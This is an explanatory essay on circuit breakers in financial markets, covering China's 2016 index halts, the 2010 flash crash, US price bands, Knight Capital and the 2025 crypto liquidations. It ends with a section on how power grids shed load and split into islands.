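The 2017 model assumed a market that worked perfectly, so a halt had nothing to fix. Greenwald and Stein (1991), in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*, modelled a market that breaks down, and traced the problem to limits on the orders traders can send. A market order trades at whatever price is available when it arrives. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept, but the trader can't add a condition such as "only if enough other buyers turn up". This matters little on a quiet day, but when a huge volume of selling arrives, a buyer who sees a price of 90 doesn't know whether an order will go through at 90, at 95, or at 80 with the price still falling.

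Subrahmanyam explains in *Stock market circuit breakers*, a review for the British government, that well-informed traders who would normally buy a cheap share stay away because they can't predict the price they will get. Their absence makes the fall worse. The single-price auction at the end of a halt may bring these buyers back, but a pause without an auction would do much less.

In Chen and colleagues' theory, buyers stay away because they fear being unable to trade later, while in Greenwald and Stein's they stay away because they are uncertain about the current price. A halt increases that fear but reduces the uncertainty, so its value depends on whether trading has already broken down when the market reaches the threshold. Chen told Vereckey that the data for March 2020 showed "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

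Another argument for halts comes from bank runs. Depositors may withdraw money they don't need because they expect others to empty the bank first. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, modelled the same behaviour among shareholders. In their model, a shock may force all investors to raise cash in either of two periods. A dealer buys whatever they sell, but pays less per share the more they sell. Some investors therefore sell in the first period without needing the money, in case a shock in the second makes everyone sell at once. If no shock comes, those sales were unnecessary.

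The ideal breaker would close the market in the first period whenever nobody really needed cash. But the regulator may be unable to tell a run from a genuine need to sell, and a halt harms people who do need cash. Bongaerts and colleagues concluded that the threshold should be loose when a shock is probably happening now, and tight when there is a moderately high chance of one later. They also found that under some conditions there should be no breaker.

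*Circuit Breakers and Market Runs* (Draus and Van Achter, 2012) presents an earlier version of the theory, with four possible outcomes that depend on the circuit breaker's threshold and on how much investors expect to lose if they suddenly need cash.

| Threshold | Expected loss from a sudden need for cash | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Very wide | Any | The breaker never fires, and a run can go ahead |
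| Tight | Small | Investors expect a halt just when they may need to sell, so more of them sell early |
| Intermediate | Large | Early selling sets off a halt, and investors trade only once they know whether they need cash |
| Very tight | Large | The market halts in both periods, and people who need cash can't get it |

Only the intermediate threshold produces the best outcome, and only when investors fear a large loss. When the threshold is tight and the expected loss is small, the breaker encourages the selling it was meant to prevent.

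### China's four-day experiment

China's CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, lost 45 percent between June and August 2015, according to Jian, Zhu and colleagues in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. The securities regulator asked for comments on a circuit breaker in September and announced the final rule on 4 December. From 1 January 2016, trading would stop for 15 minutes if the index moved 5 percent in either direction from its previous close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7 percent.

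Monday 4 January was the first trading day under the rule. The index reached the 5 percent threshold at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and by 1:33 the index was down 7 percent and the market had closed. On Thursday 7 January the market opened at 9:30 a.m. and the index hit the first threshold at 9:42. It hit the second at 9:58, within a minute or so of reopening, so investors had been able to trade for only about a quarter of an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that day, effective 8 January. The market lost more than 10 percent over the four days the rule was in force.

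Jian and colleagues tested for a magnet effect with second-by-second data on index futures. As the index neared the threshold, a further fall did not become more likely and volatility stayed about the same, but sudden price jumps became more common, especially downward ones. Their measure of volatility excludes jumps, so their finding on volatility conflicts less with Chen and colleagues' results than it seems to. Demand for immediate trades also rose, while the supply of orders to meet it did not.

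They then looked at an earlier period without a breaker, in which the index had moved far enough to have triggered one. In that period, the number of jumps did not vary significantly with the index's distance from where the threshold would have been. This is better evidence than a count of jumps near a live threshold, because it compares large moves in the same market with and without the rule, but it still rests on very few days. Jian and colleagues also describe the four days as free of major economic news. That is too strong, since a weak survey of Chinese manufacturers came out on the 4th and the central bank set a lower value for the yuan on the 7th.

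Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, studied the two days of halts. They found that the breakers failed to stabilise the market, delayed the adjustment of prices to information, and contributed to volatility and speculative trading. They also examined how the trouble spread between A-shares, the main class of mainland shares, and B-shares, a smaller class that trades in foreign currency. Individual investors dominate the market, and in the paper's account, unequal information and a shortage of willing buyers influenced the magnet effect near the thresholds.

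The rule was badly designed even if nobody rushed to sell before a halt. A price that moves at random with a typical daily change of 3 percent, the figure in Chen and colleagues' example, has about a 1 in 10 chance of falling 5 percent at some point in the day. If it does so with half the session left, it has about a 1 in 3 chance of falling another 2 points, which closes the market. If the gap were 6 points, as it is between the first two US thresholds, the chance would be about 1 in 200. Some of the apparent magnet effect in January 2016 may have come from placing two thresholds too close together in a volatile market.

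Bongaerts and colleagues have another explanation. If a future shock is possible but unlikely, selling early usually loses money. A tight breaker limits that loss because it stops trading before the early sellers have pushed the price down very far. This makes selling early a cheap way to insure against the shock, so too many people do it.

### Why the studies disagree

The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders held back from aggressive orders just before the US halts in March 2020. Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, studied 3,271 brief interruptions on two large European trading venues and found that trading became slower and less aggressive as prices approached the limit, and that falling prices reversed slightly. Subrahmanyam's review mentions a study of US index futures in October 1989 that found signs of a magnet effect before the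 price limits were triggered on the 13th, and the opposite before a limit on the 26th. Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, called the results of existing studies inconsistent and noted that most cover single shares or futures, not whole markets.

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different rules. The European interruptions were short, so a trader had little to lose by waiting, whereas China's second threshold could keep people from trading until the next day. A laboratory study supports this distinction. In *An experimental study of circuit breakers*, Ackert, Church and Jayaraman (2001) ran nine artificial markets, some with closures, some with temporary halts and some with no interruptions. Closures made participants trade earlier but did not leave prices further from the asset's true value.

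Chen and colleagues' mechanism needs investors who have borrowed heavily, and a market of cautious pension funds would have few of them. Investors' information may also matter. In an experiment reported in *Dynamic runs and circuit breakers* (Magnani and Munro, 2020), participants feared they would need cash later and received news about whether they would. A halt could improve the outcome by giving them time to learn if the news was reliable, but could make their trading worse if it was poor.

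The March 2020 finding also has a weakness, because three of the four halts came so soon after the opening that traders had little time to rush to sell ahead of them. Some traders may also not have been thinking about a halt, since there had been none for two decades.

The hardest problem is that prices often accelerate in a crash even without the prospect of a halt. Panic selling should depend on how far and how fast the market has fallen, and selling in anticipation of a halt on how close the market is to the threshold. To separate the two, researchers need falls of the same size and speed that differ only in whether a halt is possible. Clapham came close to this by comparing limits that traders could see with limits the venue kept secret. Traders can't rush to beat a limit if they don't know where it is, so a magnet effect should have appeared only with the visible limits, but it appeared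 with neither kind.

The US rule offers a similar test for whole-market halts, because the 7 percent threshold lapses at 3:25 p.m., or earlier if it has already triggered a halt. A fall from 6.5 to 7 percent could halt the market at 3:20 but not at 3:30. If traders are selling because they anticipate a halt, the selling should ease once the threshold lapses, whereas panic selling would continue. The test is difficult because it needs enough days on which the market has fallen that far.

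### Where to put the threshold

A threshold has to be far enough from the previous close that ordinary trading seldom reaches it. According to Chen, the right distance depends on how much news normally moves the market, so China should have had a wider band than the United States. Under the 2017 model, regulators can underestimate how often a proposed threshold would be triggered if they count how often prices fell that far in the past, because nobody was selling to avoid a halt during that period. The error grows as the threshold gets tighter. The second threshold needs just as much care, because people who have just been through one halt know how another would affect them.

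Making the trigger harder to predict might also help. Draus and Van Achter mention a 1995 proposal by Subrahmanyam to make halts partly random, so that traders would have no exact threshold to trade ahead of. Lera, Sornette and Ulmann (2019), in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, found in a model that a trigger based on volatility instead of price reduced the side effects. Chen proposes that regulators look for direct signs of disorderly trading. A known limit can also attract traders who want to exploit it. In Shenzhen, where a share can rise only 10 percent in a day, Chen, Gao and colleagues, in *Daily Price Limits and Destructive Market Behavior*, found that large investors tended to buy on the day a share hit the limit and sell the next day. But the hidden limits Clapham studied worked no differently from the visible ones, so the case for secrecy is weak where halts are short. Secrecy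 also makes it harder for brokers and lenders to prepare.

Traders can also leave a market before its breaker halts trading. If only one of two linked markets has a breaker, orders move to the other, which is an argument for halting both together. When limits stopped index futures in Chicago in October 1989, share trading rose substantially in New York, which had no matching halt. Halting both markets prevents this shift, but it also gives traders more reason to sell beforehand, because they won't be able to use the other market during the halt.

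A short halt followed by a reliable auction reduces that fear. Suppose the fund in the opening example would lose 0.3 percent from a 15-minute delay, instead of the 3 percent it would lose overnight. Selling at once costs 0.5 percent, so the fund would do better to wait even if it knew the halt was coming. The US 20 percent threshold lacks this advantage because it stops trading until the next trading day.

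## What stops a market crash that lasts only minutes?

The market-wide halts in New York and Seoul depend on how far an index has fallen since the previous close. On 6 May 2010 US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour without triggering one. The Dow fell as far as 995 points, or 9.2 percent, below the previous close, just short of the 10 percent threshold in the rules at the time. Even a 10 percent fall would not have triggered a halt, because that threshold applied only until 2:30 p.m. and the worst of the fall began ten minutes later.

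The event became known as the flash crash. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures markets, reconstructed it together. The trouble started in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 and trades on a single electronic exchange in Chicago. One contract was then worth about $55,000.

### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt, and buyers were pulling back. In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, a speech about the SEC's investigation, Berman (2010) said that buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had fallen from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon.

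At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. According to the regulators' final report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no condition on price or duration. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 900 in the next. If fast traders then doubled the volume by passing contracts back and forth, it would try to sell 1,800, although no new investor had arrived to hold them.

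Fast traders bought some of the contracts at first, but they don't hold large positions for long. Kirilenko and colleagues examined the trades of every account in the E-mini market and found that the combined net holdings of the accounts acting as go-betweens never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund was selling. The remaining buyers had to be longer-term investors or traders who bought the futures and sold the matching shares, which carried the selling into the stock market.

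The table covers the next half hour. Its times come from the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the final report, and CME Group, which owns the futures exchange.

| Time (p.m.) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund begins to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts | Kirilenko and colleagues |
| 2:40 | Buy orders for only 15,000 contracts remain, and prices start to plunge | Berman |
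| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, and the exchange pauses E-mini trading | Kirilenko and colleagues |
| 2:45:33 | E-mini trading resumes, and the price steadies | Kirilenko and colleagues |
| 2:45 to 2:47 | The Dow and the S&P 500 reach their lows | CFTC and SEC |
| 2:47:15 | Procter & Gamble trades at $39.37, 36 percent below its price at 2:40 | CFTC and SEC |
| 2:47:54 | A share in Accenture, a consulting firm, trades for one cent | CME Group |
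| 2:53 | The E-mini stands at 1,118, up from a low of 1,056 | CFTC and SEC |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its level before the plunge | Kirilenko and colleagues |

The one-cent trades came from "stub quotes". Some firms had to offer to buy at all times, and technically met this duty by bidding prices so low that they never expected to trade. When no serious bids were left, orders to sell at any price were matched with the stub quotes. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60 percent away from those of 2:40.

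### What the five-second pause did

Many investors leave their broker a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. In a thin market, one such sale can push the price down to the level that sets off the next. The futures exchange's software checks for such a cascade. If the waiting stop orders would move the E-mini's price by more than six points (about half a percent) in either direction, the software stops matching buyers with sellers for five seconds. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets the price at which trading restarts.

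The pause had to be automatic. CME Group told Congress that just before it, the E-mini fell 12.75 points, more than 1 percent, in about half a second on the sale of 1,100 contracts. The last six points of that fall took about five milliseconds. A once-a-second check of an index would have come too late. The futures exchange paused trading in time because its rule had it estimate the effect of the stop orders before carrying them out.

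The best evidence that the pause helped is that the gap between the highest bid and the lowest offer narrowed afterward. The gap had widened to 6.5 points just before the pause. When the market reopened five seconds later, bids were at 1,056.50 and offers at 1,056.75, the usual quarter of a point apart. The price then rose more than 40 points while the fund's program kept selling, adding about 40,000 contracts, so buyers must have returned.

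It is harder to say whether buyers returned because of the pause. The pause fires when buy orders have almost vanished, which is also when shares and futures are cheapest and bargain hunters have the most reason to buy. Any price rises after its lowest point, so a safeguard that fires near that point will look effective even if it does nothing. According to the CFTC and SEC, the same pause had fired several times in the autumn of 2008 under similar conditions. Comparing those pauses with equally sharp drops that just missed the trigger would be a better test than one afternoon in May. The pause did keep a batch of automatic sales out of an almost empty market, but nobody knows how much further the price would have fallen without it.

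CME Group has another pause, described in its *Velocity Logic*, that starts only when a price moves more than a set number of steps within a set time. Options on the affected future also stop trading and reopen a few seconds after it does, so that options traders can see the new futures price before they quote again.

### Why shares kept falling

The E-mini pause did not stop trading in shares, which hit their worst prices after the futures had begun to recover. Over the summer, Berman's team interviewed the firms that normally stand ready to buy. Each firm had, in effect, its own circuit breaker. The firms had stopped buying because rapid price moves brought them to their own limits on positions, losses or computer capacity, or because they suspected that the price data were wrong.

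These private breakers fired at different times, and each one left fewer buyers for everyone else. Procter & Gamble was already down 23 percent in the minute before it reached its low, and by Berman's estimate nobody could be found to put up about $25 million to buy the stock at that discount. A limit that protects one firm can therefore worsen a cascade for the whole market. In the branching model, the firm's withdrawal raises *n* for the others.

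The New York Stock Exchange had its own safeguard, which slowed trading in a share after a sharp move. It slowed Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52 and Accenture at 2:46:10, but both kept falling elsewhere, for another 83 and 104 seconds respectively. CME Group blamed the rerouting of orders to venues with fewer buyers. But the firms that Berman's team interviewed said the slowdowns had not kept them from trading. CME Group had an interest in praising its own pause over a rival's, and the interviewed firms had withdrawn from the market and may have wanted to explain why. Their answers do show that professionals could get around the slowdown, but not what happened to the orders of small investors, which made up many of the trades at absurd prices.

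### A moving limit for each share

Within weeks, the SEC approved a trial rule that stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent in five minutes. The rule halted trading in about a dozen shares in its first few months. It reacted only to completed trades, so a single mistaken trade could trigger it. In May 2012 the SEC approved a replacement, called the price band or limit up-limit down, which blocks such trades before they happen. It works in five steps.

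1. A central processor calculates a reference price, the average price of the share's trades over the previous five minutes. It updates the reference price only when the average has moved by at least 1 percent, and at most once every 30 seconds.
2. It sets an upper and a lower limit around the reference price. For large companies and many funds priced above $3 the limits are 5 percent away, and for most other shares above $3 they are 10 percent away. Cheaper shares have wider limits.
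3. No exchange may carry out a trade outside the limits.
4. If the lowest offer falls to the lower limit and no buyer takes it, the share enters a "limit state", which can last up to 15 seconds. The same applies in reverse when the highest bid rises to the upper limit.
5. If the limit state has not cleared after 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share stops trading in it on every venue for five minutes and then reopens it with an auction.

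Suppose a large company's shares have traded at $100 for five minutes. Its price limits are then $95 and $105. An investor sends an order to sell a huge block at any price, and it uses up every bid down to $95. The remaining shares are offered at $95, and no exchange may let them trade for less. If buyers don't take them within 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes, which gives everyone time to decide what the company is worth. Limits like these would have kept Accenture from trading at one cent on 6 May 2010.

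But the band moves with the price, so it limits how fast a share can fall but not how far. If the same share drops steadily by $1 a minute, its five-minute average stays about $2.50 above the current price. When the share reaches $70, the average is $72.50 and the lower limit is about $69. The share has lost 30 percent in half an hour without touching its limit. With a 5 percent band, a steady fall has to exceed roughly 2 percent a minute before the rule has any effect.

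The rule also has a gap between normal trading and a limit state. Suppose the share with a lower limit of $95 has a best bid of $94 and a best offer of $97. Nobody may sell to the bidder at $94, but the offer hasn't fallen to $95, so the 15-second clock never starts. Regulators call this a straddle state, and it can last all day. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Long-Lasting Straddle States* (2017) counted an average of 141 a day that lasted at least five minutes, about five times the number of formal pauses. In more than three-quarters of them, nobody traded. Most occurred in small, thinly traded shares, where the band may have been too narrow. The listing exchange was allowed to turn a straddle state into a formal pause with an auction, but no exchange had done so by late 2016.

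### 24 August 2015

The price bands had their first severe test on the morning of Monday, August 24, after steep falls in markets abroad. Futures on the S&P 500 reached their 5 percent overnight limit before the share market opened. SPY, the most heavily traded fund that follows the index, opened 5.2 percent down at 9:30 a.m., was 7.8 percent down by 9:35, and had regained its opening price by 9:40. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that the SEC counted 1,278 price-band halts that day, 1,058 in exchange-traded products, mostly funds that trade like shares, and 220 in everything else. The 1,058 halts occurred in only 327 products, about three each, and 80 percent of exchange-traded products had none.

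A fund of this kind holds a basket of shares, and trading firms keep its price close to the value of the basket. If the fund becomes cheaper than its shares, a firm can buy the fund, sell the shares and keep the difference. To do this, the firm has to know what the shares are worth and be able to sell them. On 24 August, firms often could do neither. The New York Stock Exchange opened many shares partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38 percent of the S&P 500 companies it listed, according to the SEC staff summary published as Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. Some shares that had opened then hit their price bands, and trading in them stopped again.

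When some of a fund's shares stop trading, the price of the fund itself can fall. Suppose shares that make up 40 percent of a fund are not trading, and each might be worth 20 percent less than its last price. The fund's holdings might then be worth 8 percent less than their last prices imply. A cautious firm that can't sell the shares will bid at least 8 percent less for the fund, and investors who have left orders to sell at any price will get that bid or a worse one. The fund's price then falls through its own band and trading in the fund halts, so other traders can no longer use it to offset their risks. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reported that Mary Jo White, who chaired the SEC, said some funds appeared to have traded at sharp discounts to the value of their holdings.

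Missing prices are only part of the explanation. InvestmentNews notes that a large fund of Nasdaq shares also swung violently, although every share listed on Nasdaq opened on time. Buyers were generally scarce. In the first minutes of trading, displayed orders close to the current price of exchange-traded products were more than 90 percent below normal.

The late openings, which were meant to protect individual shares, also prevented a market-wide halt. The official S&P 500 counted unopened shares at their previous close, so it lagged the market and showed a fall of only 5.2 percent. At current prices the same basket was down 8 percent, enough to trigger a 15-minute halt. The index lagged for the same reason in March 2020.

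A later repair changed the first reference price for funds that had no trade in the opening auction. That price had been the midpoint between the opening bid and offer. If a fund worth $40 opened with a bid of $10 and an offer of $41, its reference price would be $25.50. With a 20 percent limit, which applied to many funds in the first 15 minutes at the time, it could not trade above $30.60, so the rule would have blocked trading at the correct price. From July 2016 the exchanges used the previous close instead. Formal pauses became rarer in securities without an opening trade, but long straddle states became more common, so part of the improvement came from replacing one kind of interruption with another.

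### Testing halts in single shares

Halts in single shares, unlike market-wide halts, are frequent enough to study statistically. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the European Union's markets regulator ESMA, covers 8,896 halts on 20 European trading venues between April and December 2016. On most of these venues, the average halt lasted about four minutes. The main test compared trading just before and just after about 4,250 of the halts.

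The table gives the average change for the halted shares in basis points (hundredths of a percent). Volatility here means how much the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer varied.

| Time compared on each side of the halt | Change in volatility | Change in the gap between bid and offer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | +0.39 (not statistically significant) | +3.44 |
| 5 minutes | −0.36 | +1.84 |
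| 10 minutes | −1.70 | +0.79 |

Prices became less volatile over ten minutes, but trading cost more, especially straight after the halt. Both changes were small, and Guillaumie and colleagues acknowledge that their study, like those of March 2020, has no measure of what would have happened without a halt.

The main test also left out halts that came within ten minutes of another, the halts most relevant to a crash. A separate test used 24 June 2016, the day after Britain voted to leave the European Union, when 658 of 1,250 halts came in such clusters. After a cluster ended, volatility was 24 basis points lower than before it began, and the gap between bid and offer was 60 basis points narrower. Halts may help more in a real panic, or conditions may have improved more only because they were worse to begin with.

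The study also examined whether the auction that ends a halt helps traders find the right price. It predicted each share's price ten minutes after the halt from the direction it was moving beforehand, then measured how much of the prediction's error the auction price had already corrected. The figure was 34 percent, compared with 12 percent for the midday auctions that some exchanges hold on ordinary days. This is encouraging, but more news arrives during a sharp price move than at midday, so the auction after a halt has more to correct.

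Better evidence comes from the United States, because the trial rule of 2010 covered some shares before others. Guillaumie and colleagues describe a study by Brogaard and Roshak (2016) that compared the two groups. Extreme price moves became less frequent and less severe in the shares the rule covered. Contrary to the magnet effect, traders with private information seemed to hold back some of their orders, since a halt would have kept them from using what they knew.

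Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How effective are trading pauses?*, used Nasdaq order records from the same period to compare changes around pauses with changes in a control group. They found that pauses interrupted price trends and helped prices take in new information, but that volatility and the gap between bid and offer increased afterward. The volatility finding contradicts the European result, most likely because the control group accounts for the calm that would have come without a pause. The rules also differed, so the two studies are not perfectly comparable. These findings and those of Brogaard and Roshak suggest that having a limit does more to prevent extreme prices than the pause does to settle a market.

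Shares in large European companies trade on several venues at once, so Guillaumie and colleagues could also study how a halt on one venue affected the others. When the main exchange halted a share, the other venues stayed open, but traders there cancelled more than twice as many orders as they placed, and the gap between bid and offer widened from 40 to 110 basis points. Most traders were waiting for the main exchange's auction to set the price. Guillaumie and colleagues call this effect a hidden circuit breaker. When a smaller venue halted, by contrast, new orders on the main exchange rose by 28 percent. Traders move from a halted market to another if they trust the price there.

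### Stopping an order before it reaches the market

A halt interrupts everyone, including people who have done nothing unusual. Brokers and exchanges can also check each order before it can trade.

| Control | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Price limit on orders | An order priced far from the last trade | A program that follows the price down in small steps |
| Order-size limit | One enormous order | The same amount split into small orders |
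| Credit or position limit | Orders that would take one trader's total above a cap | Many traders selling at once, each below the cap |
| Message limit | Too many orders or cancellations in a given time | A few large orders |
| Kill switch | All further orders from one trader, including those still waiting | Trades already made |

The E-mini market had several of these controls in May 2010. The exchange rejected any order priced more than 12 points, or about 1 percent, from the last trade. It also rejected any order for more than 2,000 contracts, worth $110 million, when the average trade was for six. Neither limit stopped a program that sold 75,000 contracts in small pieces at the market price. Both limits exist mainly to catch typing errors, but the fund's order was not a typing error. Berman pointed to the program's lack of any limit on price or time. An instruction to stop selling if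 the price fell 2 percent in five minutes, for instance, would have halted the program before the worst of the crash.

The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, makes brokers responsible for such checks. A broker that connects to an exchange, or lets customers trade through its connection, must have automatic controls that reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or whose price or size looks like a mistake. The broker must control these checks directly and can't leave them to the customer. It must review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

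Knight Capital, one of the largest US share-trading firms, was already subject to the rule on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight had installed new software on its order-routing servers but missed one of the eight. The new software reused a signal that had once switched on a function Knight no longer used, and that function was still on the eighth server. When customers' orders arrived that morning, the server sent out small orders to fill them but kept no count of how many shares it had already bought or sold, so it kept sending them after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in the shares of 154 companies.

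Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have, and lost more than $460 million. Its computers had sent 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the firm did not treat these messages as alarms, and nobody acted on them. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old function there too.

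The firm had a $2 million cap on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but no program connected the cap to the flow of orders. The positions grew by roughly $150 million a minute. If they and the losses built up evenly, a firm-wide cap of $300 million would have stopped the server after about two minutes, with losses of about $20 million. Such a cap is truncation in the strict sense, because it holds whatever the cause of the error.

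Price-based halts were a poor substitute for automatic limits on Knight's own orders. The SEC counted only 37 companies in which the price moved more than 10 percent while Knight did over half the trading. In most of the other stocks it traded, Knight was losing money without moving the price enough to trip a breaker. By then, the market access rule had required automatic limits for a year, and Knight later paid a $12 million penalty for breaking it. But a legal requirement to have a limit does not stop any orders until someone has built and tested the limit.

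### A cascade without a common halt

Cryptocurrency exchanges have no shared trading halt and no common price bands. On 10 October 2025, President Trump announced an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell from around $122,000 earlier that day to below $105,000, and several smaller coins lost more than half their value within minutes before partly recovering. The data company CoinGlass counted over $19 billion of forced liquidations in 24 hours, affecting about 1.6 million traders.

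A liquidation works like an automatic margin call with no time to pay. A trader who puts up $1,000 to control $10,000 of bitcoin loses the whole stake if the price drops 10 percent, so the exchange's software sells the position shortly before that point. As with margin calls on shares, each forced sale can set off the next. The $19 billion is the total size of the positions that the exchanges closed, and traders lost much less than that. The trader in this example would add $10,000 to the total but lose about $1,000.

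Prices also diverged between exchanges. USDe, a coin designed to be worth one dollar, dropped to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, but stayed close to a dollar elsewhere. Traders on Binance who had pledged it as security faced liquidation at Binance's price. Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation for this and similar cases, and said that these drops came after the wider market had reached its low.

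Some exchanges had an emergency rule to close winning traders' positions when a losing trader's stake and the exchange's reserves could not cover a loss. This limits the exchange's losses but passes the damage on to other traders. A firm that owned bitcoin and had bet on a fall to protect itself might suddenly have that bet closed, and have to sell the bitcoin as well.

Comparing that evening's crash with those in the stock market can't isolate the effect of having no halts, because too much else was different. Crypto traders could borrow many times their stake, exchanges sold traders' positions within seconds, and trading went on late on a Friday, when fewer professional buyers were at work. Prices were also reacting to real news, the tariff.

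Halting trading on all crypto exchanges at once could have given borrowers time to add money, which was one of the original reasons for introducing halts in share trading after the 1987 crash. Halting only one exchange might have made things worse, because its traders would have been stuck while the price kept moving elsewhere. In Europe, when the main exchange halts, trading slows on smaller venues because traders wait for the main exchange to set a price. Crypto has no main exchange, so someone would have to decide which price to use before a common halt could work.

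## How do power grids shed load and split into islands?

Unlike the crypto exchanges, a power grid has a common signal, its frequency, that can trigger safeguards everywhere at once. Every large generator on a connected alternating-current network turns in step with the others, so a relay in any substation measures almost the same frequency, normally 50 hertz (cycles per second) in Europe and 60 in North America. Thousands of relays can therefore respond to one emergency without exchanging messages.

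### Why there are only seconds to act

A grid stores very little electricity. When customers use more power than the turbines supply, the difference comes from the kinetic energy of the heavy, spinning generators. They slow down, and the grid's frequency falls. When supply exceeds demand, they speed up and the frequency rises.

The speed of the change depends on the size of the imbalance and on inertia, the energy stored in the spinning machines. ENTSO-E's *The Inertia Challenge in Europe* (2021) defines the inertia constant, *H*, as this energy divided by the total capacity of the generators in operation. (ENTSO-E is the association of European grid operators.) The result is a number of seconds. If *H* is 5 seconds, the machines hold as much energy as they would produce in 5 seconds at full output. When a shortage begins, the frequency falls each second by

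(power deficit / system rating) × nominal frequency / (2*H*).

The 2 appears because a spinning machine's energy grows with the square of its speed, so slowing it by 1 percent releases about 2 percent of that energy.

Suppose a 50 Hz grid with an *H* of 5 seconds suddenly has a deficit equal to 10 percent of its rating. The frequency falls by 0.1 × 50/(2 × 5), or 0.5 Hz, each second. If nothing responds, it takes two seconds to reach 49 Hz, which is about where European grids start cutting off customers. Nobody can find the cause and choose a remedy in two seconds, so the first defences are automatic.

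How fast a grid's frequency changes depends on the size of the grid as well as the size of the imbalance between supply and demand. On 8 January 2021 continental Europe's grid split in two, leaving the north-west 5,800 megawatts short of power and the south-east with a surplus of the same size. According to ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021* (2021), the frequency fell by 0.06 Hz a second in the north-west and rose by 0.3 Hz a second in the south-east. It changed faster in the south-east because that part was smaller and had less spinning machinery to absorb the imbalance.

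### The layers of defence

The first layer of defence is reserves. Some generators run below full output, and when they slow, their governors open the steam or water valves further within seconds. Over the next minutes a central computer raises the output of selected power stations, and then operators start additional ones. UCTE's *Load-Frequency Control* (2004), from the rulebook of the body that then coordinated continental Europe's grid, explains that inertia and the speed of the first reserves both affect how far the frequency departs from normal.

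Grid operators size these reserves to cover a particular accident. In Texas the minimum is 2,300 MW, enough to cover the simultaneous loss of a nuclear unit and the next largest unit, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), an investigation by the US energy regulator FERC and by NERC, which sets grid reliability standards. Up to 60 percent of that reserve can come from customers who have agreed to be disconnected automatically.

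If a larger accident exhausts the reserves, relays in local substations begin under-frequency load shedding. They cut off whole districts in steps as the frequency falls past set thresholds. A relay can't measure how much power the whole grid is missing, and cutting too much would send the frequency above normal, so the relays cut more only if the frequency keeps falling. In the example above, suppose the first step fires at 49 Hz and removes half the deficit. The frequency then falls at 0.25 Hz a second and reaches 48.5 Hz two seconds later. A second step of the same size removes the rest, and the fall stops about four seconds after it began.

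Other relays protect equipment by disconnecting lines that carry too much current, or generators whose turbines could be damaged by running at the wrong speed. The table combines the thresholds that FERC and NERC give for Texas with those in UCTE's *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*.

| Grid | Frequency | What happens automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, 2006 | 49.5 Hz | Pumps at hydroelectric storage plants switch off, and many small generators may disconnect |
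| Europe, 2006 | About 49 Hz | Load shedding starts, with further steps every 0.4 or 0.5 Hz |
| Europe, 2006 | 47.5 Hz | Large power stations may disconnect |
| Texas, 2021 | 59.7 Hz | Customers in the reserve scheme disconnect |
| Texas, 2021 | Below 59.4 Hz for nine minutes | Generators supplying about 17,000 MW disconnect |
| Texas, 2021 | 59.3 Hz | Load shedding starts with 5 percent of demand |

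If shedding can't restore the balance, operators or automatic schemes may still save part of the grid by splitting it into islands, each of which must balance its own supply and demand. If the grid still blacks out, the last resort is to restart it using a few power stations that can start without outside electricity. These stations energise a line, and operators then add customers and generators in small matching amounts.

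### Where to cut

A planned split, or controlled islanding, has to keep generators that swing together in the same island. After a disturbance, the generators in one region may speed up and slow down as a group against those in another. If the swings grow too large, the groups fall out of step, and power surges back and forth on the lines between them until relays open those lines.

Many sets of lines may separate the same two groups. The best choice is usually the set with the smallest net flow, because that flow becomes a shortage on one side and a surplus on the other. Suppose the southern group has a rating of 10,000 MW. One cut would deprive it of 3,000 MW of imports. Another, a little further north, would include an extra power station in the island and leave it only 400 MW short. With an *H* of 5 seconds, the frequency after the first cut would fall by 1.5 Hz a second and reach 49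 Hz in two-thirds of a second. After the second cut, it would fall by 0.2 Hz a second and take five seconds to reach 49 Hz, which is long enough for reserves to respond.

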